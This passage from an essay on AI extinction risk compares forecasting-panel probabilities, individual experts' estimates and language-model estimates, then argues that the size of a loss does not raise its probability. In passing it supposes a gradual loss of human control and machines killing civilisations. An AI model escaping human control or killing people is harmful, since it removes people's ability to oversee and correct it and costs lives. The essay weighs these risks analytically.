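The Forecasting Research Institute asks a narrower question in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Between May and June 2026, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. Under rapid progress, it can match or surpass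 the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive, so most such catastrophes could fall far short of extinction. If the AI Impacts survey covered only deaths, its 10% would therefore be a more pessimistic answer than the 10% in the bottom row. But the survey also covers a gradual loss of control that killed nobody, which this table excludes.

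The panel's median doesn't show how much the experts disagree or how uncertain each one is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the panel's forecasts, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

Some people who work on AI give much higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade was above 10%. Spread evenly, that is more than 1% a year, about 150 times the most cautious limit on natural risk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes other estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI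 reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

These figures are estimates of different things, and Williams's condition that AI goes unregulated matters a lot. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that we can ask what an asteroid would do if nobody tried to stop it, but AI has no such baseline. Companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. A forecaster who expects governments to act could put the risk at 70% without regulation and much lower overall.

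Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade didn't seem unreasonable. But he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* in International Business Times.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 models, with a median of 10.0% and the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agree far more closely than human experts do, but this is no reason to trust the figure. They learned from text that includes the published surveys, so they are probably repeating the experts' guesses, just as the result of Laplace's rule largely reflects what is put into it.

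### A greater loss is not a likelier one

If we are alone in the galaxy, our extinction would leave it without any intelligent species. Many people would consider that a far greater loss than the extinction of one intelligent species among a million, but the size of the loss doesn't make extinction more probable.

The expected loss from extinction is P × V, where P is the probability of extinction and V is the size of the loss. Suppose P is 5%, and V is 1 if the galaxy has other intelligent species and 100 if it has none. The expected loss is then 0.05 in the first case and 5 in the second, but P is the same in both. The absence of life on distant planets doesn't make an AI system on Earth more dangerous. Evidence about the galaxy can change P only indirectly, for instance if it points to a late filter, as it does under SIA.

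How much V rises depends on what you care about. For someone who counts only the people who would die, the loss is about eight billion lives however many aliens there are. For someone who cares about the future of intelligence, it matters whether we are alone only for now. If no other intelligent species exists today, our extinction would leave the galaxy without intelligence until another one evolves, or permanently if none ever does.

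A large V can also make P seem irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. If we count every life that might ever exist, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction could outweigh every other concern. Anyone who relies on that argument should say so and shouldn't present it as evidence that extinction is likely.

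It is also unclear whether the galaxy would lose its only intelligence if machines killed us and survived. Some people would say that intelligence had survived in another form if the machines had experiences and cared about things, although billions of people would still have died. Machines without experiences might fill the galaxy with activity that mattered to nobody.

Any base rate we might one day have would also depend on whether extinction means the loss of the original species or of all intelligence. Suppose ten civilisations had completed the transition to superior AI. Five survived, four were killed by machines that went on to flourish, and one was killed by machines that then perished too. Laplace's rule would give the next civilisation a 50% chance of dying out, but only a 17% chance of leaving no intelligence behind.
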